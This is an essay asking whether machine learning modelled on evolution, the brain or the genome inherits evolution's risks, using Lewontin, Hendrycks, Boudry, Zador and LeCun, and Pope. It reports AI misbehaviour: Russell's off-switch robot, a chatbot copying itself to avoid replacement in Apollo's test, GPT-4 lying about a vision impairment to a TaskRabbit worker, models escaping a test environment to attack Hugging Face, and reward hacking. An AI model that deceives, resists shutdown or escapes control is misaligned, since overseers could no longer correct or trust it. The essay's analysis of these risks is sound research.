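# Whether machine learning that copies evolution carries evolution's risks

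## Heredity, variation and selection in nature and in machine learning

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Many of its methods are based on ideas from biology. Artificial neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI systems, began as simplified models of brain cells and their connections, which are products of evolution. Evolutionary algorithms, which date back to the 1960s, imitate evolution itself by scoring a population of candidate solutions, copying the better ones with changes and discarding the rest.

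Biological evolution has often produced traits that harm other creatures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists chimpanzees that attack other communities, lions that kill cubs and viruses whose surface proteins evade the body's defences. Whether a machine learning method reproduces such traits along with evolution's inventiveness depends on which part of evolution it copies, and the parts are easy to confuse.

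### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. In the clearer wording that he adopted later, they are roughly these:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Differences in fitness: some variants leave more offspring than others.

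The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why the wording had to change. The 1970 version required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, but selection can change a population without this. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones for a single generation, and that children inherit height. The next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on number of offspring from then on.

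Lewontin's own example is two strains of bacteria in a flask that holds more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every day and the other every two days, then after ten days each founder of the fast strain has 1,024 descendants and each founder of the slow strain has 32. A flask that began half and half is now 97% fast, though no bacterium took anything from another. Lewontin concluded that natural selection doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources, even though Darwin came to the idea by thinking about overpopulation.

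The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, meet all three conditions. Agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing power. Developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and agents can learn from one another. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace the others.

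The conditions are permissive. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so code can meet them as well as genes can. Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation need not be random, and that biology has no theoretical use for a sharp divide between natural and artificial selection. Dog breeding meets the conditions as fully as selection in the wild does. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich centre their reply to Hendrycks on this point. They argue that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and that predicting selfishness requires that information.

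### A basic evolutionary algorithm

Suppose an engineer wants a controller that steers a simulated robot through a maze. She represents each possible controller as a string of 50 numbers, which are the connection strengths of a small neural network. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Initial population. The program generates perhaps 100 strings at random. Nearly all of them drive the robot into a wall.
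2. Scoring. The program runs every controller in the maze and applies the fitness function, a score that the engineer has written. Here it might be the distance covered towards the exit.
3. Choice of parents. The program draws parents from the population, with better odds for high scorers. One common way is to pick a few strings at random and keep the best of that handful. Mediocre strings retain some chance, which preserves variety.
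4. Recombination and mutation. The program builds a new string from two parents, say the first 20 numbers from one and the last 30 from the other, and then alters a few numbers at random. Some algorithms skip the mixing and mutate a copy of a single parent.
5. Replacement. The new strings take the places of low scorers. Many algorithms carry the best string over unchanged, so that the top score never falls.

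The program goes back to scoring and repeats the cycle until some controller reaches the exit or the computing budget runs out.

In biology, fitness is the number of copies a variant turns out to leave, whereas a fitness function is someone's decision beforehand about which variants will leave copies. Running each controller alone in the maze is also a design choice, and it means that nothing in a controller's string of numbers can lower a rival's score. In coevolutionary algorithms, the score comes from encounters between candidates, such as games between two programs, so a trait that damages an opponent can lead to more copies of its carrier.

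Gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, works on a single network, with no population and no parents. It calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the error, then makes all those changes at once. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, compare it to a single round of selection on the network's initial random connections, because it cannot generate new variation on top of what the network has already learned.

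### What a method can copy

Neural networks imitate the brain. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, follow the layout of the visual cortex fairly closely, while large language models keep little of the brain beyond the idea of weighted connections between simple units. Natural selection shaped the brain, but gradient descent can train a neural network without any selection among variants. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued from this difference that AI has no reason to develop a human drive for dominance.

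Other methods copy heredity alone. Developers fine-tune a model by training a copy of it further, merge two models by combining their weights, or distil a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Another such method is the "genomic bottleneck", in which a compact code specifies the wiring of a much larger network, as a genome does for a brain. AI agents have more kinds of heritable material. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, include prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of added weights that modify a model).

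Heredity without selection does not make anything better at its task. Exact copying can only preserve a skill that already exists, and when copies mutate, the skill can be lost. *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* reports a control experiment that shows this loss. The experimenters evolved simulated agents in a maze for 45,000 generations, and the best reached 91% fitness. They then picked the parents at random but left copying and mutation running. Within 1,000 generations the population had lost its ability to navigate, and the highest fitness was 0.03%.

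The remaining methods copy the whole process, including selection. Genetic algorithms evolve strings of numbers, like the maze controllers above. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, and neuroevolution evolves the weights and wiring of neural networks. Evolution strategies evolve lists of real numbers and often adjust the size of their own mutations during the run. Two methods are more recent. In population-based training, altered copies of strong networks replace weak ones during training. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents, and test scores largely determine which agents have successors. Tierra, a digital world of programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, also belongs in this group, although nobody wrote a fitness function for it.

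Some ordinary practices fall between these classes. A company that trains ten models and keeps the best one has selected among them without breeding any. Godfrey-Smith discusses the biological equivalent, in which a disease kills off one type in a population while no members reproduce, and leans toward seeing such culling as only part of evolution by natural selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, however, presents simulations meant to show that a population can evolve without reproduction. If the company builds next year's models from this year's winner, the evolutionary cycle is complete on anyone's account, even though each model is a neural network trained by gradient descent. Rana and Singh therefore want risk assessors to look for an evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model, not just in the model itself.

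### Breeding and open selection

Boudry and Friederich classify evolving populations by who controls reproduction, the test that biologists most often apply to domestic animals. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, but most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as incompletely domesticated. An animal that escapes and mates freely has gone feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction for machines in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

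Breeding is selection in which people set the criterion and control the copying. Open selection has no set criterion, and whatever persists and multiplies becomes common. The maze algorithm is an example of breeding, and Tierra is an example of open selection. Tierra is open only in that it has no set criterion. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such worlds run inside sealed computing environments and that nobody has released them.

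The definition of breeding includes both control over copying and the choice of what gets copied, and it is possible to have one without the other. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on the ethics of machines that reproduce, proposes confining robot reproduction to a central facility, where engineers could limit the number of robots made per day, test each one before release and stop the whole process with a switch. This would give the engineers control over copying but leave open which robots should have offspring. The engineers might apply a score of their own, or they might simply copy whichever robots had lasted longest in the field, in which case conditions in the field would determine which robots reproduced.

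Breeding does not guarantee a gentle result, and Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, but they have also selected some fighting dogs for viciousness. An army that developed AI systems by keeping the most lethal ones would truly be breeding them. Breeding does change where to look for the cause of a bad trait, because the trait now depends on what the breeder wanted and how well the breeder's test measured it.

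### Selfish traits and selfish motives

The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. This definition depends only on a trait's effects, so calling a trait selfish implies nothing about what its carrier feels or intends.

Parental care shows the difference between selfish motives and selfish effects. A bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks acts from concern for them, so far as the word applies to birds. The effect is that more copies of its genes reach the next generation, and when food is short, the neighbours' chicks go without what its brood eats. A babysitter who works long hours purely for the money has a self-interested motive, but the benefit goes to somebody else's child. Selfish effects can also occur without any motive. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal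 mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, take over by apparently suppressing the replication of normal ones. In a similar mutant of another mould, *Aspergillus*, selection among the particles inside the cell favours the abnormal type while selection among whole moulds works against it, so a trait can be selfish at one level and harmful at the next.

Boudry and Friederich reserve the ordinary meaning of "selfish" for a system that understands its own situation and holds its continued existence, and potentially its reproduction, as an unconditional goal. A program with no conception of itself could still carry a selfish trait, as a mitochondrion does, so evidence of such a trait is not in itself evidence that a system is selfish in this sense. An AI assistant that spread because it really did serve its users would also leave more copies without having a selfish motive.

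### Evolution's risks

People who worry that machine learning will repeat evolution's harms have at least four different concerns, all of which come from selection. According to a better-known argument, instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. That argument does not depend on evolution, and Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), objects that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together.

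The most familiar worry is about competitive and selfish traits, such as those behind chimpanzee raids and infanticide by lions. Müller and colleagues claim that selfish replication under open selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Their claim about open selection does not automatically apply to a population that people breed.

Selection can also favor solutions that score well without doing what the designer wanted. If an engineer wants a factory to put less strain on the power grid but scores schedules only by their peak consumption, the winning schedule may run just below its peak all day. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Embodied artificial evolution*, a 2012 article about evolving physical machines and organisms, warns that evolution may find solutions far from what the designer had in mind. Engineers also value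 evolutionary methods for this ability to find unexpected solutions.

A different failure can occur even when the score is well chosen. Sexual desire spread among our ancestors because it led to children, but people who use contraception can now satisfy the desire without having children. Selection favoured the desire for its effects in earlier circumstances, which have since changed. Products of selection may therefore have goals that differ from what they were selected for. In *Reply to Boudry*, part of a later exchange, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of AI face a version of this problem, because they can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests have limited power to reveal rare but catastrophic failures.

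Finally, selection can produce resistance to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the work of Müller and colleagues, states that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. Antibiotic resistance is the usual example, but the effect can also occur in molecules that are not alive. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. When the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits the copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant form took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA would grow about 42,000-fold in an hour if the raw materials lasted. Without the inhibitor, both forms doubled every minute, so the mutant had an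 advantage only when the inhibitor was present.

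## Arguments about machines that copy the brain or the genome

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun argued that people greatly overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover, because AI never went through natural selection. LeCun soon defended this argument in public against other AI researchers.

### No natural selection, no survival instinct

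Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from elsewhere, and in animals it came from natural selection. Selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and it also built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and higher rank led to more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and a drive for dominance go together. Zador and LeCun argue that because AI systems have no such ancestry, they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

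Zador and LeCun infer from other clever animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight often, because only the strongest get to mate.

The example of elephants supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive for dominance, but it doesn't show that only natural selection can create one. If a machine could acquire a reason to protect itself in some other way, the fact that it didn't evolve would be little assurance that it was safe.

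### Instrumental convergence

LeCun's critics proposed such a way as soon as he shared the article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, made the argument from instrumental convergence by describing an AI whose only goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist being shut down, because it couldn't earn money while off, and it would seek power, because power would help it earn more.

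The computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a toy model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1, the robot earns 1 − *p* on average by leaving the human alone and 1 by pressing the button. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot has no built-in fear of death.

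Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. The toy model can include this risk. If pressing the button leads someone to stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing earns 1 − *q*, and the robot should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. So Russell's result is certain for his model, but its relevance depends on how often real situations resemble that model. Zador also remarked that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

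LeCun mostly answered with safeguards. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without protective terms, and that they could add new terms if it misbehaved. If that failed, he argued, the machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win. He added that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee.

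Only one of LeCun's answers drew on evolution. He argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans, which also benefit from staying alive and controlling resources, would try to dominate each other. In his answers about safeguards, he accepted that a badly chosen objective could produce dangerous behaviour, but predicted that people would choose well or correct their mistakes in time. Whether the machine's ancestors went through natural selection hardly matters to that argument.

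LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as ordinary correction of a side effect, but Russell saw it as proof that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not.

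Part of LeCun's case is out of date. In 2019 he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each was trained in advance and then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Agents built on language models now carry out plans with many steps.

In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this as a sign that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had planted an email that announced the shutdown and explained how the chatbot might copy itself.

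That is a fair correction of Hinton, who said that such systems want to survive as humans do, but a poor answer to Russell, whose coffee robot has no wish to survive either. The chatbot was assigned a goal, faced a threat to that goal, and took a visible way around the threat. However, the extreme instructions limit what we can learn from the test about ordinary use.

Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will work out that it needs to survive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave this way, since someone asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further, arguing that survival can't be a subgoal at all. In his sense, a cell cares about its survival because its own activity keeps it alive and could fail to. Nothing a chatbot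 writes affects whether it continues to exist. But Di Paolo is describing what a machine would need to care about itself, and Russell's robot doesn't need to care about itself to press the button.

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), Boudry stays close to Zador and LeCun's original position and expects no instinct for self-preservation unless AI systems evolve through blind natural selection. Bengio has moved further from that position. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), an article reproduced on a personal blog, he told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. This advice makes sense only if goals can produce such drives without evolution.

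### The genomic bottleneck

Zador has also worked on copying the genome. A spider can build a web soon after birth, so its genome must specify a brain that already has the skill. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but a full list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10¹⁵, so the genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring the brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, turned this limit on the genome's size into a training method.

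The method uses a large neural network that performs the task and a small "genomic" network that encodes the large one's starting connections. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that help real neurons find their partners. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the complete large network.

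1. The large network starts with random connections, and gradient descent trains it briefly on the task. For recognising handwritten digits, one round used 10,000 images.
2. Gradient descent then trains the genomic network to predict the connection strengths that the large network has just learned.
3. The genomic network is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities. Its approximate predictions replace the large network's connections.
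4. The large network resumes training from this new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds.

The aim is to minimise *J* = *E*₀ + *γH*, where *E*₀ is the error of a large network produced by the genome, before the network itself is trained, *H* is the size of the genome, and *γ* sets how heavily size counts. In practice the researchers fixed the size and reduced the error as far as they could.

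| Task | Compression | Performance before further training | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | Near the trained level | Twice its untrained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Near the trained level | Often moves by tumbling or sliding |

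At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the resulting connections, performance fell to chance, so the genome had captured how the connections were arranged, not only a suitable mix of strong and weak ones. The head start did not make networks learn faster afterwards, and it didn't always carry over to new tasks. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, but a genome for photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did.

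In a release Diamond wrote for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the authors work, Shuvaev suggests using the method to unfold a large language model layer by layer so that it could run on a phone. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to another kind of network and describes the whole path from genes through development as a bottleneck.

Nothing in the method competes, despite its biological vocabulary. It has one genome for each part of one large network, and gradient descent improves both the genomes and the network. A population appears only in a separate calculation, which illustrates why evolution might favour inborn skill. In it, an organism's chance of surviving each time step is 1 − *α*(1 − *c*), where *c* is how often it performs the task correctly and *α* is how much the task matters for survival. The organisms cannot lower one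 another's scores. Within several dozen generations, those born with the skill replace those that must learn it.

The method also passes on what the large network learned during its "lifetime", which animal genomes can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues say this is biologically unrealistic and call it Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

The genomic bottleneck copies heredity without competition between replicators. That removes evolution's route to selfish and competitive traits, because no genome can gain copies at another's expense. It also removes selection for resistance to control, because there is no set of variants in which the hardest to control could spread. This does not rule out the kind of self-protection Russell describes, which requires only a goal and a capable planner.

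Reward hacking is still possible, because the large network is still learning to maximise a score. HalfCheetah is rewarded for forward speed, and ordinary training often produces an animal that tumbles on its head or slides along on its back. The compressed networks learned only conventional running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn these behaviours. The researchers suggest that compression discourages solutions that fit the training conditions too closely. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated animal, and a simple way of exploiting a flaw in the score might survive compression.

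### Goals that differ from the training goal

The remaining risk is that a system acquires goals that differ from the criterion that shaped it, as humans did when they came to want sex more than offspring. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version of this risk for machine learning. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective the system represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

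Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for good connection strengths. The network it finds might sometimes be an optimiser too, for example if it plans ahead. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Programmers write the objective that gradient descent uses, but not the network's own objective, which is one that led to good results during training.

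Their example is an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. On this view, evolution is a search that produced brains, and brains pursue aims other than spreading genes. The authors offer the comparison with evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

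*The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the analogy between evolution and training as an inference: evolution resembles the error measure that training reduces, humans do not want to minimise evolution's measure, and so AIs will not want to minimise theirs. It then objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. This is true but barely weakens the red-door example, which needs only a criterion and a network that found another way to satisfy it.

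The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2021) raises a more substantial objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth.) He defines the analogy as three claims: an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm; the outer process does the real design work, so people don't understand the algorithm it finds; and the inner algorithm is then intelligent by itself, without the outer process running.

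Byrnes doubts that anyone will build AGI in a way that fits all three. Automated search is good at producing programs that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, and people have designed every well-known one. He therefore prefers to compare evolution with the engineers, the genome with the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a model, and an adult with the trained model.

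The mismatch remains, and Byrnes expects very difficult problems with learned goals under either analogy. A mismatch occurs even within a single human life. Suppose that pressing a button would give you the greatest possible pleasure but kill someone in your family. Most people would refuse, because they have come to value their relatives, and not just the reward signals in the brain that helped to teach them those values.

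Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy more completely. His main target is the prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable while the methods that kept it safe stop working, just as human abilities grew rapidly once culture appeared. His explanation of that history also bears on goals. He estimates that a brain making a conservative two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, its learning disappears, and natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward system but had no access to what each brain learned.

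Pope argues that this two-level arrangement makes a mismatch between fitness and human values easy to predict. In ordinary AI training, by contrast, gradient descent adjusts the network's connections directly. Pope also denies that humans were trained in one environment and then released into another. In his view, each person starts learning from birth, so a modern human and a prehistoric one are separate training runs.

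Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying the exploding cars of a manufacturer that used landmines as hubcaps. He says that to repeat evolution's result by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective does not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

### Whether a compressed genome restores the gap

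The genomic bottleneck looks like the arrangement that Pope says AI developers avoid, with an inner loop for learning and an outer loop for the genome. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that evolution, unlike machine learning, had to specify the brain through the narrow channel of DNA. Early humans could not have learned that genes exist from anything they saw or heard. A compressed genome gives a machine a similar narrow channel.

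But the method of Shuvaev and colleagues meets none of Pope's conditions. The large network has no reward system of its own. It trains on the same task the researchers use to judge the genome. In the digit experiment, it trained on 10,000 images between genome updates, so the inner loop's advantage is far less than a billionfold. And the network never trains for long on its own, because in every round the genome absorbs what the network learned and then overwrites the network.

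Pope's reassurance would be weaker if the genome specified a reward system, especially if the network then learned from those rewards for a long time. Shuvaev and colleagues mention evolving the learning rules together with the wiring as a possible extension. That would also weaken the reassurance, because it would bring the method closer to what evolution did.

Compression doesn't solve the ordinary version of the problem either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of brain-inspired approaches to safety, argues that an error that survives the bottleneck probably reflects something basic about the task or environment, not a quirk of training. Learning to go to red things instead of doors is such an error. Every door in the training mazes is red, and "go to red things" is at least as simple a rule as "go to doors", so a small genome could preserve the wrong rule.

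### How genes keep brains in line

The same biology supports a more hopeful argument. Genes cannot see, plan or react to events, yet they build honeybee brains with a million neurons and human brains with 86 billion. Most of these brains serve their genes fairly well. Animals in millions of species avoid predators, find food and mates, and care for their young. If genes can build much cleverer brains that mostly serve them, perhaps people can build AI systems cleverer than themselves that mostly serve people.

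Genes influence what an animal learns by shaping what it finds rewarding. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991, in a virtual world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had one network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. Simulated genes set the action network's starting connections, which learning could change, and the rating network's connections, which stayed fixed. The world itself gave no rewards, so a creature with a bad rating network could learn to run straight at carnivores, and would get better at it with practice. Over many generations, selection left creatures whose ratings matched what was good for them.

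Real animals also have many separate drives, such as those for food, mates and safety, with no single drive to maximise offspring. Such a drive would be nearly useless in choosing a mate, because the results arrive months or years later, if the animal lives to see them. By analogy, engineers might do better with many specific safeguards than with one master objective.

This success came only through many failures, which should temper the optimism. Almost all vertebrate species die out within a million years, and the animals alive today descend from the few lines in which the drives worked well enough. People can't risk quadrillions of failures to find good drives for powerful AI systems. Natural selection also automatically removes brains that ruin their genes' prospects, because those brains leave no descendants. An AI system that turned against people would not be removed in this way unless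 people controlled which systems got copied.

### Evolved behaviour learned from text

A machine can also acquire evolved behaviour without an evolutionary history of its own. Language models learn from text by people, who did evolve and who write about their own competition, lies and fear of death. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't cover this possibility.

Quanta Magazine recounts a 2023 test in which researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire a person through the website TaskRabbit, and gave it an account and the false name Mary Brown. It needed help with a captcha, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. The internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, so this was a statistically likely thing for Mary Brown to say, and the model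 could produce it without a survival instinct.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks such behaviour only looks like deception, much as a chatbot's declaration of love only looks like romance. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone either, but its successful deception leads to more copies of its genes. Boudry argues that once a language model is in use, its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools the user. He thinks the word "goal" is misleading in the same way, because an animal's goals are lasting drives tied to self-preservation, whereas a program's are narrow targets that depend on context.

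He grants that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough", which is a large concession for safety purposes. Mitchell, who also regards chatbots as role-players, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm while only playing a role. A stake in the outcome might make harmful behaviour more persistent, but a single fraud harms its victim just as much if the system is only imitating a fraudster.

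Another objection came from readers of Boudry's essay. One wrote that agents now pursue goals for longer and longer stretches and may soon have coherent goals that last. Another cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called their tactics functional self-preservation, but the facts he lists don't establish that. Stealing credentials and evading detection are also useful to a system that is only trying to finish its task, as instrumental convergence predicts. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely on the absence of selfish motives, since the attack happened whatever the models' motives were.

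The claim that models have nothing at stake is also weaker during development than after release. Gradient descent strengthens whatever produced high-scoring answers, and developers build on the versions that test well. If a false answer gets a high score from people or programs, the tendency to give such answers can pass into later models. Boudry himself describes AI development as domestication. Domestication is a feedback loop that can reward deception, and the model needs no more awareness of it than the moth has.

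## The dispute over whether AI is bred or naturally selected

Boudry and Friederich developed the comparison with domestication in reply to Hendrycks, who thinks that natural selection already influences which AI systems spread and will eventually matter more than their designers' intentions. His argument depends only on competition between companies and between armies, so it applies whether or not the machines copy brains or genomes.

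### Hendrycks's argument

The argument in his 2023 paper has four premises.

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so AI systems evolve by natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between armies does the selecting, and it can overpower attempts to make AI safe.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would not lead highly capable AIs to cooperate with humans.

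Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of the future to them.

On the first premise, he points out that inheritance doesn't require a new model to start from an old one. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Because software can go through many generations in minutes, he expects selection to change AI much faster than it changed animals.

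Hendrycks's argument rests mainly on competition. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the first agent can, plus anything illegal that is hard to detect. Whenever such an act is profitable, the rival gains, and other companies copy its agent or fall behind. Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken for a similar reason. If the people who check an agent's work go months without finding anything to correct, the checks start to look like a waste of money.

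Another of his examples involves no lawbreaking. A company has two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and another that has become part of daily operations and would be a nuisance to remove. When the company cuts back, it drops the first. After thousands of such decisions, the systems still running will tend to be hard to remove, although no owner wanted that and no machine planned it.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, which made it stronger and harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the surviving systems are more selfish, since a chess program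 can become harder to understand without becoming more selfish.

The third premise depends partly on how "selfish" is defined. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, whatever it intends. By that standard, mechanical looms would also count as selfish. If "selfish" means only this, his conclusion is plausible but falls well short of catastrophe. A catastrophe requires agents that deceive people, gather power and resist removal, so selection would have to favour those traits in particular.

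Hendrycks's fourth premise is a reply to the objection that evolution has also produced much kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and can expect the same in return. Helpful animals can also earn a reputation that brings them help from others. But both arrangements work only while each side has something to offer, and Hendrycks gives the example that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, who carry many of the same genes. AIs would resemble one another far more than they resemble us, so they might favour their own kind. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but the best group might contain no humans if humans added nothing to it. Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, consciences built into AI agents, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

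All the mechanisms he rejects explain how cooperation can survive when nobody imposes it. Sheepdogs became obedient without any of them, because shepherds could refuse to breed from disobedient dogs.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think those conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's prediction. They explain why with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

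In this framework, every evolving population has a place in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the ways evolution can be more or less Darwinian. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether a small change in design usually makes only a small difference to fitness, which is called a smooth fitness landscape. Godfrey-Smith also asks whether success comes from an individual's own features or from luck, and whether special cells handle reproduction, as eggs and sperm do in animals. Populations that score high on every dimension are paradigm cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow and shrink without clear births, and most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating.

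Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the paradigm case on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Rare copying errors, generally at most 1 per 10 billion DNA letters per generation, and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but often changes that designers make on purpose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including redesigns from scratch |
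| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| Direction | None | Designers predict some effects of a change and decide what to keep |

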